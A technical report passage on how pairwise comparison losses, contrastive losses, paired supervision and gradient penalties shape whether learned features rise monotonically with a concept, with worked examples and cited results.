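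For example, suppose 73% of raters say that email A is more polite than email B, and 88% say that B is more polite than email C. The score differences that best fit these results are 1 and 2, so the scores of A and C should differ by 3, and 95% of raters should put A above C. Burges and colleagues proved that the probabilities for neighbouring items in a ranking determine those for all other pairs in this way. This makes the noise model testable. If only 80% of raters put A above C, no set of scores can fit all three results.

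Raters determine the unit of this scale, because two inputs differ by 1 when 73% of raters compare them correctly. If people find it as hard to compare balls of radius 10 and 11 as balls of radius 40 and 44, the feature will follow the logarithm of the radius.

The hinge loss does not recover these differences. For any p strictly between 50% and 100%, the average hinge loss for one pair is lowest when d equals the margin, so the best difference is the same for a pair that raters get right 60% of the time as for one they get right 99% of the time. Not every pair can have this difference at once. With a margin of 1, if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. With the squared hinge loss and the same margin, the best difference for a single pair is 2p − 1, which depends on p but doesn't add up across pairs as the logistic differences do.

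Real raters may not follow the logistic model. A common alternative assumes normally distributed errors, but the two models may be hard to tell apart from the data. If both give a 73% chance that a rater picks the input with the higher value when the difference is one unit, the logistic model gives 88% for two units and 95% for three, while the normal model gives 89% and 97%.

A threshold in perception would be a bigger problem for the logistic model. *Just Noticeable Differences* (2015) points out that two images can look different while an attribute seems equally strong in both. Suppose raters can't distinguish radius 30 from 31, or 31 from 32, and so split evenly on both pairs, but can sometimes see that 32 is larger than 30. The model gives two inputs the same score when raters split evenly, so all three radii get the same score and it also predicts an even split between 30 and 32.

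Raters' errors can also depend on something other than the concept. Suppose raters correctly order balls of radius 20 and 30 in 99% of sharp photographs but only 70% of blurry ones. The best difference in the feature is 4.6 for the sharp pair and 0.85 for the blurry pair, so the feature must depend on sharpness as well as size. The feature again mixes degree with confidence, this time the raters' confidence.

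Label collection can also cause a different kind of error. Parikh and Grauman ordered whole categories, such as eight people by how much they smile, and applied that order to every photograph of those people. A photograph of a usually cheerful person frowning is therefore labelled as smiling more than any photograph of a gloomier person. A feature that recognised the people would fit these labels better than one that measured their smiles.

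Finally, most training sets contain only one label for each pair, so the network can estimate p only by treating similar pairs alike. If it is flexible enough to memorise each label, it will make every d as large as the weight penalty allows, and the differences will no longer reflect how often people disagree.

### Both scores can fall

Both losses depend only on d, so training can increase d while lowering f(A), as long as f(B) falls by more. In the training step with the two balls, both values rose.

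*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both inputs' scores fall. Let f = w·φ, where φ, a number that describes the input, is 1 for the preferred input a and 2 for the other input b. Then d = w − 2w = −w, so the only way to increase d is to lower w. This also lowers the preferred input's score, which is w. The example includes a third input, c, which is not compared with anything and whose score depends on a separate weight. The table starts from w = 1, gives c a score of 0.5, and uses the logistic loss with a step size of 1.

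| | Score of a (preferred) | Score of b | Score of c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| After one step | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| After two steps | −0.30 | −0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

After two steps, a is correctly above b, but it has dropped below c, although the only judgement given favoured a. This happens because a and b share a weight that has a stronger effect on b. As Fageot and colleagues note, the model is linear, so nonlinearity can't be the cause.

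Language models show the same behaviour. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six Llama models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise logistic loss to two responses to the same prompt. A response's score reflects how much more likely the response is under the fine-tuned model than under the original. The scores of the preferred and rejected responses each rose at some training steps and fell at others.

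In this work, "monotonic" describes how a score changes when someone adds a comparison to the training data, not how a feature changes with a concept in the input. Bareilles and colleagues distinguish monotonicity of the difference between two scores, which holds under mild conditions, from monotonicity of a single score, which often fails.

For one small training step of size η on a pair, the changes are approximately

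change in d = ηk |∇f(A) − ∇f(B)|²,

change in f(A) = ηk ∇f(A) · (∇f(A) − ∇f(B)),

where k = 1 / (1 + exp(d)) and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The first expression contains a square, so d increases whenever the two gradients differ. The second is positive only if ∇f(A) · ∇f(A) is greater than ∇f(A) · ∇f(B). In the example with φ, the two products are 1 and 2, so f(A) falls.

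These formulas describe a step on one pair. Bareilles and colleagues also ask what happens to a fully trained model when someone adds one comparison with a very small weight and trains it to the nearby new minimum. They prove that d for that comparison doesn't decrease if four conditions hold:

- The scores change smoothly with the model's weights.
- The loss and any weight penalty are twice continuously differentiable, and the loss always falls as d increases.
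- The model is at a minimum where the total loss curves upwards in every direction.
- Some small change in the weights would change d.

The logistic loss meets the second condition, but the hinge loss doesn't because it has a kink at the margin and is flat beyond it. The loss (1 − d)² also fails because it pulls d back towards 1 when d is larger, an objection that *Deep Relative Attributes* had raised to squared losses in general. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing one doesn't mean that d will decrease.

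The third condition is more restrictive than it looks, because many networks add an adjustable constant to their output. Changing this constant shifts all scores equally and leaves every d the same, so the loss is flat in that direction. A weight penalty that includes the constant can fix this.

The result is stronger for a linear probe on frozen activations. With the logistic loss and a squared penalty on all the probe's weights, the training loss has only one minimum, and the added comparisons can have large weights. Adding any number of comparisons that favour A over B never lowers the best d for that pair.

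Guarantees for a single score need much stronger conditions. Bareilles and colleagues consider a table that records how strongly a push on each response's score would move every response's score, including its own. They study graded comparisons, where people also say how much better one response is. They show that strengthening a judgement moves both scores in the expected directions if, in every row, no entry exceeds the one for that response's effect on itself. For a language model, the table would have a row for every possible response to the prompt, and they consider the condition highly unlikely to hold.

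The Bradley-Terry model with a separate number for each item, and a penalty that keeps the numbers small, guarantees that favourable comparisons never lower an item's score, but it can't score new items. Fageot and colleagues look for linear models that keep this guarantee and can also score new items. One such model scores a video by adding a number for its channel to a number for the video itself. A comparison can then affect other videos from the same channel, but it affects the compared video more.

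Falling scores don't by themselves stop a feature from being monotonic, because the definitions concern only the order of the values. They are a problem for anyone who relies on the values themselves, for instance by treating every email above 5 as polite, because further training can move all the scores. Learning one comparison can also put an input in the wrong order relative to inputs outside that comparison, as the drop below c shows.

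### Losses based on similarity

Many other losses also compare inputs but don't teach a network any order. They train it to produce an *embedding*, a list of numbers for each input, in which similar inputs are close together. In the supervised contrastive loss, similar means having the same class label. The loss for an input i, called the anchor, and another input p of the same class is

−log( exp(κᵢₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(κᵢⱼ/τ) ),

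where κ is the similarity between two embeddings, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over all the other inputs in the batch. Training then averages this over anchors and their partners. InfoNCE has the same form but needs no class labels, since the partner is typically an altered copy of the anchor, such as a cropped version of the same photograph.

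The formula resembles the pairwise logistic loss, which can be written as

−log( exp(f(A)) / (exp(f(A)) + exp(f(B))) ).

The exponents in the pairwise logistic loss contain each input's own feature value, so swapping A and B changes the loss. Contrastive losses instead use the similarity between two inputs in the exponents. This similarity is the same in both directions, so these losses can't encode which input has more of the concept.

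Treating degrees of a concept as classes doesn't help make a feature monotonic. Suppose we label balls as small, medium or large and train with the supervised contrastive loss. The loss uses the labels only through whether two balls have the same one. If we swapped the labels "medium" and "large" throughout the data, every loss value would stay the same. A feature could therefore put the large balls between the small and medium ones without increasing the loss. MonoCon and MonoLoss, despite their names, also reward similarity rather than the order of a concept.

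Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-N-Contrast*, trained networks on outdoor webcam pictures labelled with the temperature. The supervised contrastive loss produced embeddings that didn't follow the order of the temperatures. Ordinary regression, which trains the network to predict the temperature directly, wasn't much better, since its embeddings grouped the pictures by webcam.

### Contrastive losses that use order

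Zha and colleagues changed which inputs appear in the sum. Their loss, Rank-N-Contrast, pairs the anchor with every other input in the batch, one at a time. For each partner, the sum includes only inputs whose labels are at least as far from the anchor's label as the partner's is.

Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a 20-year-old, and the others show a newborn, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. When the 30-year-old is the partner, the loss rewards the network for making the anchor more similar to the 30-year-old than to the newborn or the 70-year-old. When the newborn is the partner, the loss compares it only with the 70-year-old. Together, these comparisons favour an embedding in which the 30-year-old is most similar to the anchor, followed by the newborn and then the 70-year-old.

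Zha and colleagues proved that if the loss is close enough to its lowest possible value, the similarities to every anchor follow the order of the label distances. In the temperature data, the rank correlation between embedding similarities and label similarities was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for ordinary regression. The embeddings also reduced the average error in predicting age from 6.63 to 6.14 years on one set of faces.

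An ordered embedding doesn't have to contain a monotonic coordinate. Suppose the network places ages 0 to 100 evenly around a semicircle. The distance from any anchor then grows with the difference in age, so the embedding has the order that the loss rewards. One coordinate, the height above the diameter, rises until age 50 and then falls, so it is the same at 20 and at 80. The other coordinate, the position along the diameter, changes steadily with age, but it may rise or fall, because mirroring the semicircle leaves every distance unchanged. If the embedding had only one coordinate, the ordering of distances would force it to be monotonic, though still in an unknown direction.

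Rank-N-Contrast also needs more information than the pairwise losses, because it depends on which of two differences is larger. For example, if three balls have radii of 10, 20 and 35 pixels, the middle ball is closer in size to the smallest when size is measured by radius, but closer to the largest when it is measured by the logarithm of the radius. The pairwise logistic loss would use the same labels in both cases, but Rank-N-Contrast would train towards different embeddings. For politeness, which has no agreed unit, it isn't obvious which labels to use.

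More recent work moves even further towards using the size of the differences. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Order Learning*, object that Rank-N-Contrast treats inputs slightly beyond the partner in the same way as those far beyond it. Their loss for an anchor i is proportional to

−log( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ exp(κᵢⱼ/τ) / Σⱼ bᵢⱼ exp(κᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where b is the squared difference between the labels of i and j, and a is approximately 1/b. For the 20-year-old anchor, b is 100 for the 30-year-old and 2,500 for the 70-year-old. Every pair in the batch therefore contributes to the loss, which draws inputs with similar labels together and pushes those with distant labels apart.

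Lee and colleagues compared their method with others at estimating age from faces.

| Average error by dataset | MORPH II | CLAP2015 | AgeDB-DIR | CACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-N-Contrast | 2.47 | 4.72 | 6.14 | 5.14 |
| NumCLIP (2024) | 2.08 | 2.55 | 5.42 | 4.11 |
| CLOC (2025) | 2.84 | 4.14 | 6.87 | 4.66 |
| SLACE (2025) | 2.18 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 4.23 |
| Contrastive Order Learning | 1.96 | 2.46 | 5.15 | 4.18 |

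The new method is the best of these on three of the four datasets, but its lead over SLACE is small. A low average error suggests that the predicted age usually rises with the real one, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would rise if one person aged while the lighting and pose stayed the same. The loss also doesn't determine the direction of the embedding, since it uses only squared differences between labels.

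Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of labels needed. *Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Deep Regression with Generalized Ordinal Rankings* (2025) builds on a method that uses labels for only a small part of the data and infers the order of the remaining inputs from the similarities between their embeddings. It argues that the known distances between labelled inputs should help correct this order. Some labels are still necessary because similarities alone can't determine which end of the order has more of the concept.

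## What different kinds of pairs guarantee

What a feature learns from comparisons depends on which inputs the researcher pairs. A *ranked pair* has two independently drawn inputs, such as photographs of two different balls, and a label for which ball is larger. A *controlled pair* shows one ball at two sizes under the same lighting, with the larger one marked. A *matched pair* shows two balls of the same size under different lighting. Neither ball is larger, so the researcher penalises any difference between the feature's two values, usually using the squared difference.

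### What a perfect fit would secure

Suppose that training data are unlimited, that every combination of size and brightness can occur, and that the feature fits every possible pair perfectly.

With ranked pairs, the feature then meets the definition of ordering across all pairs. The earlier continuity proof shows that if the concept and the feature are continuous, the feature must depend on the concept alone. If the concept can only be present or absent, the feature can still carry other information, as c + s does.

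A perfect fit to controlled pairs guarantees only that the feature increases with the concept when everything else is held fixed. For example, the sum of the pixel values on a black background orders every controlled pair of balls correctly by size, but it ranks some small, bright balls above larger, dim ones.

With matched pairs, a perfect fit means that the other factors have no effect on the feature, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature is monotonic. The scrambled feature with values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 fits every matched pair, and so does a feature that gives every image the same value.

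A feature that fits all the matched pairs equals g(c) for some function g. If it also fits all the controlled pairs, g is strictly increasing, so the feature orders all pairs correctly and carries no information beyond c. This argument doesn't need continuity, so it also covers concepts that are only present or absent. For example, the feature c + s fails on matched pairs because it differs between two inputs that both lack the concept but have different values of s.

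| Training pairs | What a perfect fit secures | A flawed feature that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Ordering across all pairs | c + s, if the concept is present or absent |
| Controlled | All-else-equal monotonicity | The pixel sum on a black background |
| Matched | No dependence on the other factors | The scrambled feature, or a constant |
| Controlled and matched | Ordering across all pairs, with no dependence on the other factors | None |

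### How much can leak through a nearly perfect fit

Real features don't fit perfectly. To see how much a small error can hide, let

f = c + a·s,

where c and s are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a is a positive number that sets how much the other factor affects the feature.

In a controlled pair, s is the same for both inputs, so it cancels out of the difference d. The feature therefore makes no ordering errors for any positive a, even a = 100. The gradient of the pairwise loss with respect to a is also zero, so on controlled pairs the loss does nothing to reduce the leak.

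In a ranked pair, the feature puts the inputs in the wrong order if the difference in s outweighs the difference in c. Let x be the amount by which c is higher in one input, and let y be the amount by which s is higher in the other. An error occurs when 0 < x < a·y. The difference between two independent uniform numbers has density 1 − |x|, and either input can be the one with the higher c, so for a ≤ 1 the error rate is

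2 ∫₀¹ (1 − y) ∫₀^(ay) (1 − x) dx dy = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − y)(ay − a²y²/2) dy = a/3 − a²/12.

| a | Errors on controlled pairs | Errors on ranked pairs | Average squared difference on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 14.6% | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.25% | 0.0017 |

With a = 0.1, the feature orders almost 97% of ranked pairs correctly, which would be a good result for most rankers. But anyone who knows c can still recover s exactly, because s = (f − c)/a. In a network, c could come from another feature. Reducing a makes s harder to recover if the feature's values are noisy, but without noise, s can be recovered exactly for any nonzero a.

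Ranked pairs do push a towards zero, but only weakly. The leak raises d on some pairs and lowers it on others, and the logistic loss increases more on the pairs where d falls than it decreases on the pairs where d rises. When a is small, the gradient is roughly 0.04a.

On matched pairs, c cancels instead, so the squared difference is a²(s₁ − s₂)². The average of (s₁ − s₂)² is 1/6, so the average penalty is a²/6. Its gradient is a/3, about eight times as large as for ranked pairs. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies a by 2/3. If a starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.33, then to 0.22, and is below 0.01 after ten steps.

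The penalty can't be the whole training objective, however. If f = w(c + a·s), the average penalty is w²a²/6, and training can reduce this to zero by lowering w instead of a, which makes the feature constant. Ranked or controlled pairs prevent this because a constant feature has d = 0 on all of them. The penalty is also hard to interpret without knowing the feature's scale, because dividing every value by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller without changing the order or the leak relative to the concept.

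### When another factor rises with the concept

Ranked pairs lose most of their value if the other factors always change along with the concept. Suppose the brightness of every ball in a collection is its radius divided by 50. A feature that measures only brightness then orders every training pair correctly by size.

On a controlled pair with radii 20 and 30, both with brightness 0.5, this feature gives both balls the same value. The logistic loss is then 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 guess. On new photographs in which size and brightness are independent, the feature orders only half the pairs correctly.

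More data from the same collection won't help. For any q between 0 and 1, the feature

(1 − q) · radius/50 + q · brightness

has the same value on every ball in the collection, so the loss is the same for all q. The architecture and the starting weights decide which of these features the network learns. Matched pairs from the collection don't help either, because any two balls of the same size also have the same brightness.

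A few photographs that break the link between size and brightness can affect which feature the model learns. If 1% of the training pairs are controlled, a pure brightness feature can't bring the average loss below 0.0069, while a feature that responds to size can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. As the brightness feature separates the other pairs, their gradients shrink, but the gradient on each controlled pair stays at −0.5. The controlled pairs therefore have most of their influence late in training, and a researcher who stops early may miss it.

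The labels can cause the same problem even when size and brightness are independent. If raters unknowingly judge size by c + 0.1s, a feature that fits their answers perfectly will include the leak, and no test that relies on the same raters' answers will detect it.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what several kinds of pairs can guarantee about a generative model, which turns a list of latent numbers into an image. They split disentanglement into two properties. In their example, the factors are an object's size, shape and colour, and the first latent number, z₁, is meant to control size.

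- *Consistency* means that the object's size never changes while z₁ stays fixed, whatever happens to the other latent numbers.
- *Restrictiveness* means that changing z₁ alone changes nothing except the size.

Disentanglement combines consistency and restrictiveness. To define consistency, Shu and colleagues draw z₁ once and the remaining latent numbers twice, generate an image from each of the two resulting sets, and measure the size in each image with an ideal encoder that always reads the true factors. Consistency requires the expected squared difference between the two measurements to be zero. The definition of restrictiveness has the same form, but z₁ is drawn twice, the rest are drawn once, and the encoder measures shape and colour instead of size.

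For an encoder, consistency means that the size feature stays the same when the true size is fixed and the other factors vary, which is what a perfect fit to matched pairs guarantees. Restrictiveness means that changing only the true size leaves every feature except the size feature unchanged. For example, suppose an encoder has a size feature c and a brightness feature s + 0.5c. The size feature is consistent but not restrictive, because enlarging the ball also raises the brightness feature.

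Shu and colleagues proved several rules for combining these properties. Here I and J are sets of factors.

- Consistency for I is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the factors outside I.
- Consistency for I doesn't imply restrictiveness for I, or the reverse.
- If consistency holds for I and for J, it holds for their union and for their intersection. The same is true of restrictiveness.
- If every single factor is consistent, every factor is disentangled. The same is true if every single factor is restricted.

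The intersection rule is useful when nobody can collect pairs that share only one property. If one set of pairs guarantees consistency for size and shape together, and another for size and colour together, then size alone is consistent.

Some of the rules need there to be a way to get from any permitted combination of factors to any other in steps that each change only the factors in I or only those in J, without leaving the permitted region.

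These properties closely match the report's three kinds of pairs. *Rank pairing* uses ranked pairs. *Match pairing* uses pairs that share the values of some known set of factors, and it has two special cases. In *share pairing*, only the chosen factor stays the same, which gives matched pairs. In *change pairing*, only the chosen factor changes, which gives controlled pairs without a label for which is higher. Share pairing ensures consistency and change pairing ensures restrictiveness, but neither can determine a direction.

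Shu and colleagues drew a figure in which size grows with z₁, but noted that monotonicity is unrelated to consistency and restrictiveness. The scrambled feature, for example, is both consistent and restrictive if the other features don't depend on size.

### The theorem for ranked pairs

To train a generative model on ranked pairs, a researcher draws two lists of latent numbers, generates an image from each, and labels the pair by whether z₁ in the first list is at most z₁ in the second. Real pairs are labeled by true size instead. Shu and colleagues proved that if the generated triples of two images and a label have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the generator and the encoder that inverts it are both consistent for size.

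The proof resembles the continuity argument for ordering across all pairs. In real triples, the label marks a ball as no larger than the other only when that is true, so the same must hold in generated triples. If two images had the same z₁ but showed balls of different sizes, lowering z₁ very slightly for the larger ball would make the label wrongly mark it as no larger. The label would also be wrong for nearby latent values, so such triples would occur with positive probability, and the generated distribution would not match the real one.

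The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The distributions match exactly.
- An encoder can recover every factor from the image. A photograph too blurry to reveal the ball's exact radius breaks this assumption.
- The generator and encoder are continuous in the continuous factors.
- The continuous factors have a joint probability density, and the permitted combinations are connected as described above.

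The theorem allows the factors to be correlated, but no factor may determine another. In the collection where brightness equals radius divided by 50, all the balls lie on a line in the plane of size and brightness, so the two factors have no joint density and the theorem doesn't apply.

Unlike a pairwise loss, exact matching also prevents z₁ from carrying less information than the true factor. Shu and colleagues give the example of a latent number that encodes a person's age group when the real factor is their age in years.

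The guarantee holds even for concepts that are only present or absent, because of how the label treats ties. Two inputs that both lack the concept have equal degrees, so the label "at most" is true whichever comes first. If the latent number were c + s, the label would be false in one of the two orders, and the generated labels would have the wrong distribution. Most pairwise losses use only pairs with a clear winner, which leaves out the information from ties.

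The theorem states only that z₁ is consistent, but its proof also uses the fact that a higher z₁ never goes with a smaller ball. A generator that matches the ranked pairs exactly is therefore also monotonic. Share pairing guarantees the same consistency but not monotonicity.

Rank pairing, share pairing and exact labels for a single factor don't guarantee restrictiveness for that factor. To prove this, Shu and colleagues constructed a generator with an angle z₁ and a point (z₂, z₃) spread evenly over a disc. The real images show the angle and the point, but the generator first rotates the point by the angle. Rotating an evenly filled disc leaves it evenly filled, so the generated images and labels have the same distribution as the real ones. But changing z₁ alone also moves the point, which violates restrictiveness. In the encoder, the angle feature would depend only on the angle, while the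 features for the point would depend on both the point and the angle.

### Experiments with paired supervision

Shu and colleagues tested the theory on five image datasets whose factors they knew, including dSprites and Shapes3D, which shows coloured objects in a simple room. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. They then fitted a separate encoder to invert each generator. Their consistency score for a feature is

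1 − (average squared difference on matched pairs) / (average squared difference on random pairs).

Dividing by the difference on random pairs removes the effect of scale, so shrinking the feature no longer improves its score. For f = c + a·s, the score is 1/(1 + a²), which is 0.8 at a = 0.5 and 0.99 at a = 0.1. A feature can therefore score close to 1 and still let anyone who knows c recover s exactly. The scrambled feature gets a perfect score, so the experiments don't test monotonicity.

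The results mostly followed the theory. One result in six tests of the intersection rule disagreed, and Shu and colleagues traced it to GANs that had failed to match the distribution under one training setting. Share, change and rank pairing all gave consistently high disentanglement when they supplied pairs for every factor. GANs don't meet the theory's assumption that the generator is invertible, but Shu and colleagues report that this caused no problem in practice.

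Across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although in theory neither implies the other and training had targeted only one at a time. The correlation must come from how the networks tend to learn, so a different architecture or dataset could break it without any change in the supervision. Shu and colleagues think the correlation has misled researchers into believing that labels or shared values for one factor are enough to disentangle that factor.

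### Why an encoder trained on comparisons gets less

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an encoder trained with a pairwise loss. The encoder doesn't have to reproduce the images, so its features need not be invertible and it need not match the distribution of real pairs. Its only training signal is which input has more of the concept, so the loss doesn't change if, for example, the encoder discards everything about the shape of the ball.

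For a continuous concept, the continuity proof shows that perfect ordering would still exclude the other factors. But the proof requires zero errors, and a low error rate guarantees much less. For example, RankNet reached 97.7% accuracy on artificial data. In the model f = c + a·s, that accuracy would correspond to a ≈ 0.07, which still allows exact recovery of s when c is known. RankNet's errors may have had other causes, but we can't determine this from the accuracy alone.

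GANs don't match distributions exactly either, so the guarantee is an idealisation for them too. But a generative model at its theoretical optimum must have a consistent latent number, while an encoder can fully minimise its loss on controlled pairs and still have a large leak.

### Comparing whole datasets

A related approach compares datasets instead of pairs of inputs. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) filter a base dataset to get others in which a concept is present to roughly a chosen degree. They then train a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base.

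Let t be the degree of the concept and b the degree that the filter aims for. If the filter's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the log-odds that an input comes from the filtered dataset are

constant − (t − b)² / (2σ²).

The base distribution appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a correlation between size and brightness in the base data does no harm, as long as the correlation is not perfect and the filter depends only on size.

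One filtered dataset is not enough. If the filter aims for a radius of 30 pixels, balls of radius 20 and 40 get the same log-odds, so the classifier can learn only the distance from 30. Subtracting the log-odds for two filters, with targets b₁ and b₂, gives

(b₁ − b₂)(t − (b₁ + b₂)/2) / σ² + constant,

which is linear in t. A constant remains because each filtered dataset has its own. With targets of 40 and 20 pixels and σ = 5, the difference rises by 0.8 per pixel, so it is 4 higher for a ball of radius 35 than for one of radius 30.

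Rajendran and colleagues extend this to n concepts at once. They assume that an unknown, invertible and differentiable function turns latent variables into the observed data, and that the degree of each concept is a weighted sum of those variables. They prove that n + 2 datasets, including the base, are typically enough to recover every concept up to a shift, a non-zero scaling and the order of the concepts. Earlier methods for recovering a whole generative process needed about as many datasets as there are latent variables. With 1,000 latent variables and 5 concepts of interest, this means 7 datasets instead of roughly 1,000.

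The filters must vary enough. For any two concepts, for example, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. The learner does not have to be given the filters' target degrees or the concepts each dataset filters on.

This result makes differences between feature values comparable, which perfect ranked pairs do not, because they determine a feature only up to an increasing transformation. But as with raters' disagreements, the spacing depends on an assumption about errors, here that the filter is equally precise at every degree of the concept. The result is weaker than the one for ranked pairs in that the scaling factor can be negative, so the feature might fall as the concept increases. A single label identifying which of two filtered datasets has more of the concept would settle the direction.

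The filter must also depend only on the concepts. If someone selecting large balls is more likely to accept bright ones, brightness affects both the log-odds and the recovered feature.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables. The correlation between recovered and true concepts averaged 0.96 to 0.98 with two concepts and 0.87 with four. Artificial data is a much easier setting than photographs or text, where nobody can check whether concepts are weighted sums of hidden variables.

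### Where pairs come from

People can easily supply ranked pairs. Shu and colleagues point out that it is easier to say which of two objects is larger than to measure either with a ruler. For pairs that share a property, they similarly argue that collecting photographs of different people in the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses. But two photographs that people judge equal may differ slightly in the concept, in which case a strong penalty on matched pairs also suppresses the feature's response to the concept.

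Controlled pairs are harder to find, so researchers usually make them. For text, they edit a sentence or write two versions of it. Much else can change along with the intended concept, as in the word pairs of Liu and colleagues.

One way to handle imperfect pairs is to average over many of them. Rajendran and colleagues analyse a method that takes true and false answers to the same questions, subtracts a language model's activations on each false answer from those on the true one, and averages the differences. They argue that if the pairs are diverse, differences unrelated to truth cancel out, leaving the direction that represents truth.

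Averaging over many questions removes differences that are as likely to go one way as the other, but not systematic ones. Suppose 80% of the true answers contain a hedge such as "it depends", compared with 30% of the false answers. Half of the hedge's effect on the activations then remains in the average difference, however many questions the researcher adds.

In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 2023 model, adding the average difference to the activations raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 28.8%. Adding a random direction of the same strength gave 25.8%. The direction is therefore related to truthful answers, but it may also encode hedging or some other trait common in true answers.

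For images, a generative model can produce both halves of a pair. Errors here can be worse for training than having no pairs at all. Suppose a tool that enlarges balls also brightens them slightly, so that raising c by x also raises s by kx. For the feature f = c + a·s, the difference is then

d = (1 + ak)x.

Training increases a because k is positive in the generated pairs, whereas in true controlled pairs k is zero and the loss does not depend on a. A feature that measures only brightness would order every generated pair correctly, as it did in the confounded collection.

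In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested generated pairs for a different purpose, to describe in words what vision models' features respond to. They moved a vision model's activations on an image up and down along a feature's direction, then used a diffusion model to turn each result back into an image. The two images should differ only in the feature's concept. A language model that accepts images compared such pairs and wrote a description of the concept. GPT-4.1 then used the description to predict which new images would activate the feature.

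Meissen and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the fraction of predicted activations that were real with the fraction of real activations that were predicted. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Images used for comparison (F1, %) | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
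| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The columns for tissue samples and satellite images use descriptions by GPT-4.1. Generated pairs beat random images in only one of the four columns, and on tissue samples and satellite images they were worse than showing no comparison images.

Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept. Many facial concepts, such as glasses or a hat, are local additions that a model can remove without changing the rest of the face. But "open water" may fill a whole satellite image, so removing it means replacing the image, and it is unclear with what. Politeness may be closer to open water than to glasses, since it can depend on every sentence in an email.

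The scores are indirect evidence about training because they measure how useful the descriptions are, not how much else changed between two images. Poor image quality could also have lowered them. The method is also limited as a way to check a feature, because it creates the pair by moving along the feature's own direction. If that direction mixes size with brightness, the generated balls will differ in both, and the feature will still order them correctly.

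Meissen and colleagues also searched for the real images closest to the altered activations, hoping to find natural pairs that differed only in the concept. The images they found did worse than random images on all three datasets, which suggested to them that such pairs are rare.

A researcher can measure other factors in both images, such as brightness, and discard pairs in which those factors changed. This controls only for the factors the researcher measured, so a network can still learn from any other factor that the generator changes along with the concept.

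## Gradient penalties and monotone layers

If the two inputs in a controlled pair differ only slightly in their degree of the concept, dividing the difference in the feature's values by the difference in degree approximates the feature's derivative with respect to the concept. When the concept is itself one of the network's inputs, backpropagation can compute this derivative directly, so a researcher doesn't need pairs. The researcher can then penalise the network wherever the derivative is negative, or build the network so that the derivative is never negative.

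### The penalty on negative derivatives

Suppose a network scores job applicants, and one of its inputs, x, is years of experience. If the score h should never fall as experience rises, the penalty is the mean of

max(0, −∂h/∂x)²

over some set of applicants. For example, if the derivative is 2 for one applicant, −0.1 for a second and −0.5 for a third, their penalties are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.087. When the score should rise with several inputs, the researcher adds up the penalties for each. Training then minimises the ordinary prediction error plus a constant times the penalty.

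The penalty resembles a squared hinge loss with a margin of zero. It penalizes the score only where it falls as experience increases, so a score that does not depend on experience incurs no penalty because its derivative is zero everywhere. Any training incentive for the score to rise with experience must come from the prediction error.

A derivative also describes a function only near one point. If every applicant in the set has either 5 or 15 years of experience, the score can dip between 8 and 12 years without penalty.

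### Monotonicity holds where the penalty is sampled

The choice of points therefore matters. In *Monotonicity Regularization*, Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared two choices from earlier methods, the training data and points drawn uniformly from the whole input space, with their own. For each batch of training data, they drew an equal number of random points, picked 1,024 pairs from the combined set, and mixed each pair as λx′ + (1 − λ)x″, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some mixtures lie between two training points, and others between a training point and a random point.

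They counted a point as a violation if the derivative with respect to any input that should have been monotonic was negative there. The table gives the share of points that were violations, on test data from three datasets and on uniformly random points for the largest, Blog Feedback.

| Points used for the penalty | COMPAS, 13 inputs | Loans, 33 inputs | Blog Feedback, 280 inputs | Blog Feedback, random points |
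|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.84% | 100.00% | 76.29% | 76.17% |
| Uniformly random | 2.16% | 6.94% | 78.99% | 0.05% |
| Training data | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 3.86% |
| Mixtures | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

On Blog Feedback, the uniform penalty almost eliminated monotonicity violations on random points but did not measurably reduce them on real ones. The violation rate on real points was 79% with the penalty and 76% without one, and both figures are uncertain by about 7 points. Test error rose little, from 0.139 without a penalty to between 0.139 and 0.143 with one.

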